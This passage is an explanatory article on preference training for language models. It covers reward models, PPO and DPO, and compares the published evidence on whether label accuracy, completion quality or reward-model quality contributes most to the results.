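# Reward model quality and completion quality in RLHF: which contributes more to the result

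## How completions, labels and reward models enter preference training

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. The first stage, pretraining, teaches a model to continue text from the internet, but a model that does this well may still ignore a request or make up an answer. Preference training addresses this by having people, or other models standing in for them, read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer then adjusts the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

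Preference training requires texts to compare and judgements about them. RLHF also requires a reward model, a second network that learns from the judgements to score any text. A developer with a fixed budget has to decide whether to spend it on better texts, more careful judging, or a larger and better-trained reward model. Researchers have published conflicting advice on this, and much of the conflict arises because they intervened at different points in the pipeline.

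### One prompt through the pipeline

A *prompt* is a request, such as "Why do leaves turn red in autumn?" A *completion* is the text a model writes in response, and the *policy* is the model being trained.

Before any comparison takes place, the developer runs supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate completions that people wrote as demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues had about 13,000 prompts for this step and a team of about 40 contractors. The resulting SFT model then answers the leaf question twice. Sampling is random, so the two completions differ: one explains that chlorophyll breaks down while the leaf makes red pigment, and the other claims, just as fluently, that frost rusts the iron in the leaf. A labeller picks the first. That choice is the preference label, and it makes one completion the *chosen* and the other the *rejected* member of the pair. (Ouyang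 and colleagues speeded this up by having labellers rank between four and nine completions at once, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt.)

From here the developer can train a reward model and then the policy, or train the policy on the pairs directly.

### The reward model and PPO

The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that returns a single number, the score $r_\phi(x,y)$ of completion $y$ to prompt $x$. Nobody supplies target scores. The network learns from the labels through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers the first. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the loss as

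$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen completion, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the chlorophyll completion scores 2.0 and the rust completion 0.5, the difference of 1.5 corresponds to an 82% chance that a labeller prefers the first, and the loss on the pair is 0.20. Swap the scores and the loss is 1.70. Training lowers the average over all pairs.

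The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the two completions' scores. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so it can't be used to tell whether the completions were excellent or dreadful. Their quality still matters because it determines what kind of text the reward model is trained on.

Next the policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes fresh completions to a pool of prompts that need no labels. The reward model scores each one, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, makes high-scoring completions more probable. The objective is

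$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average, over completions the policy writes, of the logarithm of each completion's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty. If a completion is twenty times as probable under the policy as under the reference, its log-ratio is 3.0, so at $\beta=0.1$ it needs 0.3 of extra reward to offset the penalty.

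Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalising the policy. The reward model is accurate only near the text it was trained on, and an unpenalised policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring completions. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

### DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues proposed, drops the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, and in that solution the reward of a completion equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Substitute this into the Bradley–Terry loss and the prompt term cancels, since both completions share it. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

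$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The policy's probabilities, measured against the reference, now serve as the scores. At the start the policy and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen completion up and that of the rejected one down, with the most weight on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint enters through the reference model inside the loss, so there is no separate KL term. In standard DPO, the policy trains on a fixed set of pairs and generates no completions during training.

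### Two places where completion quality enters

"Completion quality" can refer to the completions in the labelled dataset or to those the policy samples during reinforcement learning. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the first "offline" and the second "online" in its diagram of the two methods.

DPO trains the policy directly on the dataset completions, making them and similar text more or less probable. In PPO, the dataset completions influence the policy indirectly, by shaping the reward model, and the policy then learns from completions it generates itself. PPO is therefore limited by what the policy samples. If the policy never produces a correct explanation of why leaves turn red, even a perfect reward model cannot reward one.

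The source of the dataset completions varies considerably between projects. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from their own SFT models and some from policies already trained with PPO. Ivison and colleagues list 17 models as sources for UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that many experiments use, from GPT-4 down to Falcon-40B-Instruct. When the pairs are on-policy, meaning that the model in training wrote them, the dataset completions and the policy's own samples start out similar and become less so as the policy changes.

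The quality gap in a labelled pair is the chosen completion's quality minus the rejected one's, so no experiment can change one of these three quantities while holding the other two fixed. For example, widening the gap without changing the chosen completion requires a worse rejected completion. Two researchers can therefore interpret the same result differently.

### Label fidelity and reward model quality

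Label fidelity is how often the labels in a dataset agree with the preferences they are meant to record. It is hard to measure because the true preferences are rarely known. The contractors who labelled Ouyang and colleagues' training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement must be error and some must be real difference in taste, but the agreement rate does not separate the two.

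Reward model quality is a property of the network that learned from those labels. Researchers usually measure it by pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the truly better completion gets the higher score, or by best-of-N, which means sampling N completions and checking how good the top-scoring one is. Poor labels reduce reward model quality, but so can the way the model is trained. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Processing all pairs from each prompt together stopped the overfitting without any change to the labels. They also chose a reward model with 6 billion parameters, partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable. Coverage matters too, since a network trained only on comparisons of everyday chat has little basis for scoring a proof.

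Ivison and colleagues varied the size and training data of reward models separately. They trained models with 13 and 70 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback alone (60,908 pairs) or a mixture of six datasets (259,851 pairs). This tests reward model quality, but it is not a clean test of label fidelity because the mixture adds new prompts and completions as well as new labels.

DPO removes the reward model as a source of error, but errors in the labels still go directly into the policy. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces the method by noting that a reliable reward model is hard to train. Developers commonly use an existing reward model to label the data for DPO, however, and in that case the reward model's mistakes are the label errors. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025), for example, scored completions with a 27-billion-parameter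 reward model and built its DPO pairs from the scores.

### What an experiment has to hold fixed

Comparing two off-the-shelf preference datasets gives only weak evidence about what causes a difference in results, because the datasets usually differ in prompts, size, labellers and source models. A researcher can separate the effects of completions and labels with a factorial experiment. This involves making one set of pairs from good completions and one from poor completions, then training on each set twice, once with accurate labels and once with a share of the labels flipped at random. Prompts, number of pairs, starting model, algorithm and training settings stay the same in all four runs. The quality gap between the two completions in a pair should also be similar in both sets, because otherwise the pairs in one set may be easier to tell apart.

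The table gives two invented sets of scores for such an experiment.

| Completions | Labels | Score if the effects add | Score if they interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Noisy | 52 | 52 |
| Poor | Accurate | 56 | 53 |
| Good | Noisy | 55 | 52 |
| Good | Accurate | 59 | 60 |

In the additive case, accurate labels add 4 points and good completions add 3, regardless of the other factor, so it is fair to say that labels matter slightly more. In the interacting case, accurate labels add 1 point with poor completions and 8 with good ones. The interaction is the difference between those two effects, 7 points. Because of it, there is no single answer to which factor contributes more. Teams could correctly report that label accuracy hardly matters or that it matters a lot, depending on whether they worked only with poor completions or only with good ones.

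The design partly confounds label noise with the quality of the chosen completions and the gap between chosen and rejected ones, because flipping a label changes which completion counts as chosen. If one completion in each pair deserves 8 out of 10 and the other 4, flipping a fifth of the labels lowers the average quality of the chosen completions from 8 to 7.2 and the average gap from 4 to 2.4, even though the texts are unchanged. Raising completion quality without controlling the gap may also lower label fidelity, because two excellent completions are often hard to rank.

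Published designs address parts of this problem. Pan and colleagues used a different two-by-two, crossing high and low chosen quality with large and small gaps. They then built extra datasets that kept the chosen completions identical and changed only the rejected ones. Ivison and colleagues cut their larger datasets down to a common size before comparing DPO with PPO. For their best-of-N tests, they gave every reward model the same 16 completions per prompt, so that only the scores could differ. That control isn't possible in PPO, because even if two runs start from the same policy, their reward models push it in different directions and are scoring different text after some updates.

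### The tests that recur

All of these experiments need a measure of how good the trained policy is. A few benchmarks appear again and again:

- AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo to judge completions to 805 instructions against GPT-4 Turbo's own; the length-controlled version, from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimates the win rate if both sides wrote equally long completions.
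- Arena-Hard, from Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, has a model judge completions to 500 difficult user prompts against those of a fixed baseline model.
- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, is a set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems with definite answers.
- IFEval, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, has about 500 prompts with instructions a program can check, such as a minimum word count.
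- TruthfulQA, from Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, asks 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception.

AlpacaEval's length correction makes its win rates less sensitive to how verbose a model is. When Dubois and colleagues asked one GPT-4 model to be either concise or verbose, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. Even so, *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports that AlpacaEval's rankings now match those of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, less closely than when AlpacaEval was released.

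Small differences on any of these tests may be due to chance. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 questions, according to *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026), so a policy that gets half of them right has a sampling error of about 1.4 points either way. On the roughly 500 prompts of IFEval, the error is about 2 points. Randomness in training adds further error, which is why Pan and colleagues averaged three runs. IFEval scores may also overstate how well a model follows instructions, since *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) finds that most models overfit to a small set of checkable constraints. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) presents evidence that some of GSM8K's text was in the pretraining data of four small open models. Such leakage probably inflates scores more than it inflates the difference between two policies built on the same base model, and these experiments mostly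 rely on differences.

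## The view that labels matter more than the completions they rank

In their June 2024 comparison of DPO and PPO, Ivison and colleagues claim that correctly deciding which completion in a pair is better matters more than having good completions in the pair. If they are right, a developer can take completions from cheap models and spend the savings on judging them.

Ivison and colleagues make the claim in three slightly different forms. In the introduction, they say that the quality of the preferences matters more than the quality of the completions. In the main text, they say that per-aspect labels, which combine separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, matter more than the quality of the models that wrote the completions. In the appendix, they say that GPT-4's selection of chosen and rejected completions matters more than the strength of those models. All three versions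 rest on one experiment with parts of UltraFeedback, which they ran to find out why UltraFeedback had beaten every other dataset they tried.

### Fourteen datasets and one starting model

Ivison and colleagues started with TÜLU 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter SFT model built on Meta's Llama 2. They trained it with DPO on one preference dataset at a time and ran each policy on 11 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks into six categories (factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following) and averaged the category scores. The SFT model scored 56.8 before any preference training.

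| Dataset | Type | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Human | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Human | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | Human | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | Synthetic | 19,465 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
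| StackExchange | Web | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | Human | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | Synthetic | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, per-aspect average | Synthetic | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

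The four datasets missing from the table scored between 56.9 and 57.2. (The count of fourteen includes UltraFeedback twice, once for each way of scoring it.) Almost all the gains were in truthfulness and instruction following. Factuality stayed within a point of its starting score on every dataset.

Ivison and colleagues concluded that synthetic datasets generally work better than human or web datasets, and that per-aspect labels work better than overall judgements. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated each completion from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following, and gave it an overall score. Ordering the completions by the average of the four ratings produced a policy that scored 0.7 points higher than the one produced by ordering them by the overall score.

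Averaging could help because independent errors partly cancel. If each rating equals the true quality plus an independent error with standard deviation $s$, the error in the mean of four ratings has standard deviation $s/\sqrt{4}=s/2$. GPT-4 probably makes related mistakes about the four aspects of one text, so the real reduction would be smaller.

The 0.7 points are only weak evidence for this. Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback*, a page describing the dataset, lists 63,932 prompts and 17 models, with ratings for 24% of the possible combinations, or about four completions per prompt. A new way of scoring can change which two of the four are paired, so the comparison changes some of the completions as well as the labels. Argilla, the data-annotation company whose release of UltraFeedback Ivison and colleagues used, also found a defect in the original overall scores. Some completions had the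 top score of 10 but a highly negative written critique, and Argilla traced the problem to roughly 2,000 examples. If any of these remained in the version with overall scores, some of the 0.7 points come from avoiding that defect.

Chance could also produce a difference of this size. Ivison and colleagues report an average of 62.2 in one place and 61.7 in another for what they describe as the same PPO set-up on UltraFeedback. DPO may vary less from run to run than PPO, but they don't report repeated DPO runs.

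Size explains some, but not all, of UltraFeedback's lead over the other datasets. Subsets with about 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs score between 57.3 and 58.6, and HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs and human ratings, scores within that range. But when Ivison and colleagues cut HH-RLHF and Nectar down to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback, the resulting policies scored 57.8 and 58.4, well short of UltraFeedback's 61.0.

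Training on votes from Chatbot Arena users raised instruction following by more than 6 points and cut the safety score by 24 points or more. Without the safety category, the 2023 votes would rank behind only UltraFeedback and Nectar. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers generally prefer more toxic completions. If so, the labels may record the voters' preferences accurately, and the policy would still lose points because those preferences differ from what the benchmarks reward.

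UltraFeedback has a similar problem. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that a widely used version of the dataset reduces the four ratings to a single verdict per prompt, which forces a choice whenever helpfulness conflicts with safety. Averaging the ratings with equal weights is one such choice. It might suit these 11 benchmarks better than the overall score does without being any closer to what people prefer.

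### Strong, middling and weak completions

Comparing whole datasets can't separate labels from completions. The subset study in the appendix is an attempt to do better by staying within UltraFeedback.

Ivison and colleagues ranked the 17 source models by the average rating GPT-4 gave their completions, then split them into groups. The strong group runs from GPT-4 (4.50) to Bard (4.12), the middle group from Vicuna-33B (3.95) to UltraLM-13B (3.63), and the weak group from WizardLM-7B (3.44) to Falcon-40B-Instruct (2.57). For each group, they kept only the completions its models wrote. They used the highest-scoring completion to a prompt as chosen and a random lower-scoring one as rejected, and collected 10,000 prompts this way. They then trained TÜLU 2 13B with DPO on each set.

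| Training data | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Average | Gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 47.8 | 56.6 | 44.2 | 56.8 | – |
| Strong models only | 46.5 | 58.9 | 47.6 | 57.3 | 0.5 |
| Middle models only | 48.5 | 60.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 | 1.3 |
| Weak models only | 47.3 | 60.5 | 46.2 | 57.5 | 0.7 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 50.9 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 61.0 | 4.2 |

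Completions from GPT-4 and its peers did no better on average than completions from weaker models such as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. Ivison and colleagues called this result surprising and reasoned that, since the choice of source model made so little difference, GPT-4's preferences between completions must matter more.

They also divided UltraFeedback by the source of its prompts, and concluded that the choice of prompts matters while the strength of the models makes relatively little difference. The prompt subsets averaged from 56.7 to 58.9, but they range in size from 811 to 20,939 pairs. The two closest to 10,000 pairs, with prompts from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, scored 58.1 and 58.6. At matched size, changing the prompts moved the average by 0.5 points, while changing the strength of the models moved it by up to 0.8. The prompt subsets differ more within individual categories. For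 example, UltraChat's prompts gave a reasoning score 2.8 points higher than Evol-Instruct's.

### Why the flat result does not show that labels matter more

An experiment has to vary both labels and completions to show that labels matter more. The subset study by Ivison and colleagues varied only the completions, with GPT-4 rating every completion in every group. It found a small effect from completions but didn't measure the effect of labels, which could be even smaller. In the factorial design described earlier, the study covers good and poor completions under one kind of label and lacks the conditions with worse labels.

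The closest thing to a test of varying the labels was the switch from overall scores to per-aspect averages, which changed the average result by 0.7 points. Varying the strength of the source models changed it by 0.8 points. The datasets differed in size, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the claim that labels matter more.

The study also had little chance of detecting an effect of completion quality. Training on the full dataset added 4.2 points, while the subsets added between 0.5 and 1.3. The 0.8-point difference between groups is small compared with the range across the 14 datasets, but large compared with the subsets' gains, since the middle group gained more than twice as much as the strong one. One reported run per group is too few to tell whether the middle group's advantage is real, especially when two PPO runs of the same design apparently differed by 0.5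 points. The data are consistent with completion quality having no effect, and also with an effect as large as most of the gain achievable with 10,000 pairs.

A further difficulty is that the quality gap between chosen and rejected completions differs between the groups. In the strong group, the models' average ratings lie within 0.38 points of each other, on a scale that stops at 5. In the weak group, they spread over 0.87 points. Pairs from strong models are therefore likely to contain two good completions of similar quality, while pairs from weak models more often contain a passable completion and a bad one. In an invented example, the chosen completion averages 4.6 in the strong group and 3.6 in the weak group, and the gaps are 0.5 and 1.5. If a point of chosen quality and a point of gap help the policy equally, the groups will tie, even though both quantities matter a lot. Pan and colleagues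 later varied the two separately and concluded that the quality of the chosen completion plays the dominant role in DPO.

The way the subsets were built makes narrow gaps more likely. Each prompt has about four completions, so few prompts have several from the same group. If the models were chosen at random for each prompt, about 22% of prompts would have at least two completions from the four strong models, and nine in ten of those would have exactly two. When there are only two, pairing the highest-scoring completion with a random lower one just means ranking those two. In the full dataset, a completion from GPT-4 can be paired with one from Falcon. That may partly explain why the full dataset did so much better, in addition to its having six times as many pairs.

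Using the same judge throughout doesn't guarantee equally accurate labels either. GPT-4 may have made more mistakes in the strong group, where the pairs were probably harder to rank. It was also judging some of its own writing there. Extra label errors would lower the strong group's score and hide a benefit from better completions.

In the subset study, which used GPT-4 as judge, DPO as the algorithm and 10,000 pairs, Ivison and colleagues saw no overall advantage in collecting pairs only from the strongest models. Training on pairs written entirely by weak models still raised truthfulness by 3.9 points and instruction following by 2.0. This is evidence against treating preference training as imitation of excellent text. It is less clear that GPT-4's labels produced the gains, because the paper doesn't include a control run on the same weak pairs with randomly assigned labels.

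### The ledger of contributions

Ivison and colleagues also rank the parts of preference training by importance: preference data, then the algorithm, then the reward model, then the prompts used during PPO. They based the ranking on changing one part at a time and keeping each change before making the next. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, gives the early steps in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, and the rest are in the paper's results.

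| Step | Average | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 56.8 | – |
| Train with DPO on HH-RLHF | 58.1 | +1.3 |
| Replace HH-RLHF with UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +2.9 |
| Replace DPO with PPO | 62.2 | +1.2 |
| Enlarge the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters | 62.8 | +0.6 |
| Mix in more maths and coding prompts | 62.4 | −0.4 |

Lambert writes in Interconnects that the team could not reliably get more performance from the last two changes. The larger reward model improved some benchmarks, mainly in maths, and left others unchanged.

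In a step-by-step tally like this, the points credited to each change depend on the order of the steps whenever the effect of one change depends on another. This is easy to check with four of the paper's runs, in which Ivison and colleagues trained with both algorithms on both datasets, using 60,908 pairs each time.

| | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

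Going from the top left to the bottom right adds 4.4 points by either route. If the data changes first, the new data adds 3.2 points and PPO adds 1.2. If the algorithm changes first, PPO adds 0.1 and the new data adds 4.3. PPO's share of the improvement is therefore 27% on one route and 2% on the other, even though the runs are the same. The shares differ because PPO helped with UltraFeedback but hardly helped with HH-RLHF. Averaging the two routes is a reasonable convention and gives 3.75 points for data and 0.65 for the algorithm, but PPO's effect still depends on the dataset.

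Data still ranks above the reward model, whichever is changed first, but the size of its effect depends on the starting dataset. With DPO and equal numbers of pairs, moving to UltraFeedback adds 4.3 points from StackExchange and 2.6 from Nectar. The reward model step has no comparably weak starting point, because the smaller reward model already has as many parameters as the policy. A team that began with a much smaller reward model might have attributed a larger gain to reward models.

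The lower part of the ranking is also less stable. When Ivison and colleagues repeated the main steps on Llama 3 8B, a newer and smaller base model, DPO on UltraFeedback added 2.8 points. Switching to PPO then added 0.8 and the 70-billion-parameter reward model added 0.9, so the gains from the algorithm and the reward model were nearly the same. The mixed prompts then lowered the average by 6.9 points, mostly because reasoning performance collapsed.

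The ledger does not support the claim that labels matter more than completions, because the 2.9 points from replacing HH-RLHF with UltraFeedback came from changing the prompts, completions and labels together.

When Ivison and colleagues kept PPO and replaced HH-RLHF with UltraFeedback, the average score rose by 4.3 points. The new data could affect the policy only through the reward model trained on it and through the prompts, which came from the same dataset. Unless most of the gain came from the new prompts, a better reward model must have produced much of it. Ivison and colleagues nevertheless count this kind of gain as a contribution of data, and their separate entry for the reward model covers only the increase in its size. Their ranking therefore means that changing the dataset helped more than enlarging the reward model, which is compatible with the quality of the reward model mattering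 a great deal.

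## The view that the quality of the chosen completion matters most

In August 2025, Pan and colleagues gave advice almost opposite to that of Ivison and colleagues. They argue that the quality of the chosen completions largely decides how good a policy DPO can produce, and that the rejected completions only need to differ enough from the chosen ones to give the policy something to learn. A developer who agrees would spend the budget on excellent chosen completions, for example by sampling many and keeping the best, and would worry much less about the rejected ones.

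Pan and colleagues support this with theorems about the DPO loss and with controlled experiments. The experiments are the stronger half of the case.

### Good completions that are missing from the data

According to Theorem 4.1 in their paper, if an excellent completion to some prompt appears in none of the preference pairs, a step of gradient descent on the DPO loss leaves that completion's probability unchanged. If this is right, DPO can't promote excellent completions that are missing from the dataset, however accurate the labels are.

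The proof treats each completion's log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as a number that training can adjust independently of the others. The DPO loss contains only the log-ratios of completions in the dataset, so its derivative with respect to any other log-ratio is zero.

This can't be exactly right even for a table, because probabilities have to sum to one. Suppose the policy gives the chosen completion a probability of 50%, the rejected one 20%, and an excellent one that is missing from the data 30%. Multiply the first by 1.1 and divide the second by 1.1, and the total comes to 103.2%. Rescaling to 100% cuts the missing completion to 29.1%. (It would gain if the rejected completion had started out more probable than the chosen one.)

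Language models depart much further from the table, since the same weights produce every completion. With learning rate $\alpha$, an update on one pair changes the log-probability of a third completion $y$ by about

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\approx\alpha\beta w\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

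where $w$, between 0 and 1, is the weight DPO gives the pair. The change is zero only if the update is at right angles to the direction that makes $y$ more probable. An update that favours the chlorophyll explanation of red leaves over the rusty one will probably also favour a better-written chlorophyll explanation that isn't in the data.

*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence of how large this spillover is. In one experiment, GPT-2 large, a 774-million-parameter model, wrote 16 completions to the prompt "Let's talk about". In all 120 pairs of completions, the two gradients were nearly at right angles, which suggests that an update on one completion has little effect on an unrelated one. But the prompt can lead to text on any subject, and two correct answers to the same question probably overlap much more. Small effects can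 also add up over tens of thousands of training pairs.

Pan and colleagues' own results rule out the literal reading of the theorem. DPO on UltraFeedback raised their model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.7% to as much as 36.5%. Hardly any of the text that the policy wrote for that test can have appeared word for word in the training pairs, so by the theorem its probability shouldn't have changed. The results still allow the weaker claim that DPO has no direct signal for excellent completions missing from the data and must generalise to them from worse ones, though how well it does so is an empirical question.

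### When DPO turns into imitation

Pan and colleagues show in their Theorem 4.5 that DPO approximates SFT on the chosen completions when those completions stay fixed and the current policy writes a new rejected completion at every step. The chosen completions might stay fixed because experts or a stronger model wrote them.

The argument starts from the gradient for a single pair. Write $\hat r(y)$ for DPO's implicit score, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$. The gradient is

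$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

When the two scores are close, the sigmoid is about one half. The average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ over the policy's own samples is exactly zero, because the policy's total probability stays at one whatever its weights are. The rejected term therefore drops out, and the remaining term is the gradient of SFT on $y_w$, multiplied by $\beta/2$. Taking the sigmoid to the next order, $\sigma(z)\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac z4$, adds a KL penalty:

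$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

The rejected term cancels only if the rejected completions come from the current policy and are independent of the chosen ones, given the prompt. Ordinary preference datasets meet neither condition, because other models or an earlier version of the policy wrote the rejected completions, and a judge compared the two completions in each pair to decide which to reject.

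The approximation is also accurate only when $\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)$ is close to zero. Pan and colleagues rely on $\beta$ being small, typically between 0.03 and 0.1, but $\beta$ multiplies a log-ratio that can become large during training, especially for long completions. Suppose the chosen completion's log-ratio exceeds the rejected one's by 30. At $\beta=0.1$, the true sigmoid weight is 0.05, while the linear approximation gives −0.25, which has the wrong sign.

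Nobody compares completions in this set-up. The fixed completion counts as chosen even if the policy has learnt to write a better one. This makes DPO's resemblance to imitation less surprising, and the theorem has little bearing on how much accurate labels add when someone does compare completions.

Within these limits, the results closely matched the prediction. Pan and colleagues trained the same model both ways, using their best completions as the fixed ones. With UltraFeedback prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 35.8% after SFT and 37.6% after this online DPO. Scores on the other four benchmarks differed by less than a point. But online DPO scored higher in nine of the ten comparisons across two datasets, so the rejected completions may have contributed a little.

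Ordinary DPO on best-against-worst pairs reached 36.5% on AlpacaEval 2, barely more than SFT. It beat SFT by 5.1 points on TruthfulQA, 3.3 on IFEval and 3.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. Imitating the best completions therefore worked nearly as well as DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but not on the other three benchmarks.

### Five tiers of completions

For the main experiments, Pan and colleagues started from Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, both public datasets, and gathered completions from the datasets and from Mistral models. A Skywork reward model scored every completion. They then selected five completions for each prompt and labeled them best, high, medium, low and worst.

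One series of datasets always used the worst completion as rejected and varied the chosen one. The other always used the best as chosen and varied the rejected one. These are the UltraFeedback results, with the average Skywork scores alongside:

| Chosen / rejected | Chosen score | Rejected score | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no DPO | – | – | 12.7 |
| Low / worst | −4.90 | −8.54 | 25.8 |
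| Medium / worst | −4.18 | −8.54 | 26.7 |
| High / worst | −3.22 | −8.54 | 30.9 |
| Best / worst | −0.93 | −8.54 | 36.5 |
| Best / low | −0.93 | −4.90 | 34.5 |
| Best / medium | −0.93 | −4.18 | 34.2 |
| Best / high | −0.93 | −3.22 | 33.6 |

Improving the chosen completion from low to best added 10.7 points. Making the rejected completion worse, from high to worst, added 2.9.

The first series doesn't isolate chosen quality, because the gap in reward score grows with it, from 3.6 to 7.6 points. The second series allows a rough correction. Widening the gap by 5.3 points there raised the win rate by 2.9 points, so the 4.0-point increase in the first series might account for about 2.2 points of its win-rate gain. That leaves 8.5 points for chosen quality, if the two effects simply add. A direct comparison also suggests that chosen quality matters more than the gap. The best/high pairs have a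 narrower gap than the low/worst pairs (2.3 against 3.6 points) but produced a win rate 7.8 points higher.

The asymmetry is much weaker on the other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Gain from better chosen (low to best) | Gain from worse rejected (high to worst) |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 10.7 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| MMLU | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| IFEval | 0.9 | 1.4 |

On GSM8K and IFEval, all the differences are about the size of the sampling error, so these results don't support either view. Pan and colleagues say that performance rises on every benchmark as the chosen completion improves, but scores on these two dip at the medium tier.

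The results for Open Assistant 2 are similar on AlpacaEval 2, where better chosen completions added 5.7 points and worse rejected ones added 1.3. On IFEval, DPO lowered the score from the SFT model's 74.3, but better chosen completions reduced the loss, giving a score of 72.3 instead of 66.5.

### Separating quality from the gap

Pan and colleagues' two-by-two experiment on UltraFeedback pulls the two quantities apart. These are its results, along with those for the two extra datasets that kept the chosen completions and swapped the rejected ones:

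| Dataset | Chosen score | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, large gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
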